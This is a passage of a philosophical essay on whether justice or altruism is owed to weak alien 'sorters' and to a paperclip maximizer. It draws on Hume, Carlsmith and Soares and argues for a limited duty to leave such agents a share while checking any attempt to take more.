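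One defence of Hume is that his imagined creatures don't mind depending completely on others, so they have no reason to resent being left out of justice. This fits his text badly, since he says we would never feel the effects of their resentment, which implies that they have some. It also wouldn't excuse humans for leaving the sorters out of justice, because the sorters have gone to war over heaps before and would surely resent an invader who scattered their correct heaps.

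A sorter without feelings is a harder case. *In search of benevolence* (Carlsmith, 2021) asks what it would mean to be altruistic towards a paperclip maximizer, and what to give it for Christmas. A box of paperclips is an excellent present if altruism means helping others get what they want. But the maximizer wouldn't enjoy the paperclips or anything else, so if altruism means making others feel better, there is nothing to give it.

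The second answer soon becomes too generous. A paperclip maximizer wants every atom within reach, so a duty to satisfy its wants would never end, and a billion copies might seem to have a billion times the claim. A duty to leave such an agent some territory, and not to destroy what it has made there, is easier to defend. That duty is limited however much the agent wants. Humans could also stop the maximizer from building rockets, because they would owe it a share but not the chance to take theirs.

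Humans might be prudent to treat the sorters well if stronger aliens were likely to judge them for it. Soares doubts that the stars are full of beings who punish those who exploit the helpless, and says such beings would influence a paperclip maximizer only as far as they could increase or reduce the number of paperclips it gets. Humans can't count on a reward either, but they don't need one to care about the sorters, just as people keep old horses without expecting anything in return.

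Humans could also be wrong about which creatures have feelings, or about which are too weak to matter. Hume writes that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans "tempted us to imagine" that the relation was like that between humans and animals, and that Europeans then abandoned the restraints of both justice and humanity. People who want a planet's metal have a motive to decide that its inhabitants feel nothing. If humans had 10²² stars within reach, they would lose very little by leaving the sorters their planet while they tried to find out whether the sorters have feelings.
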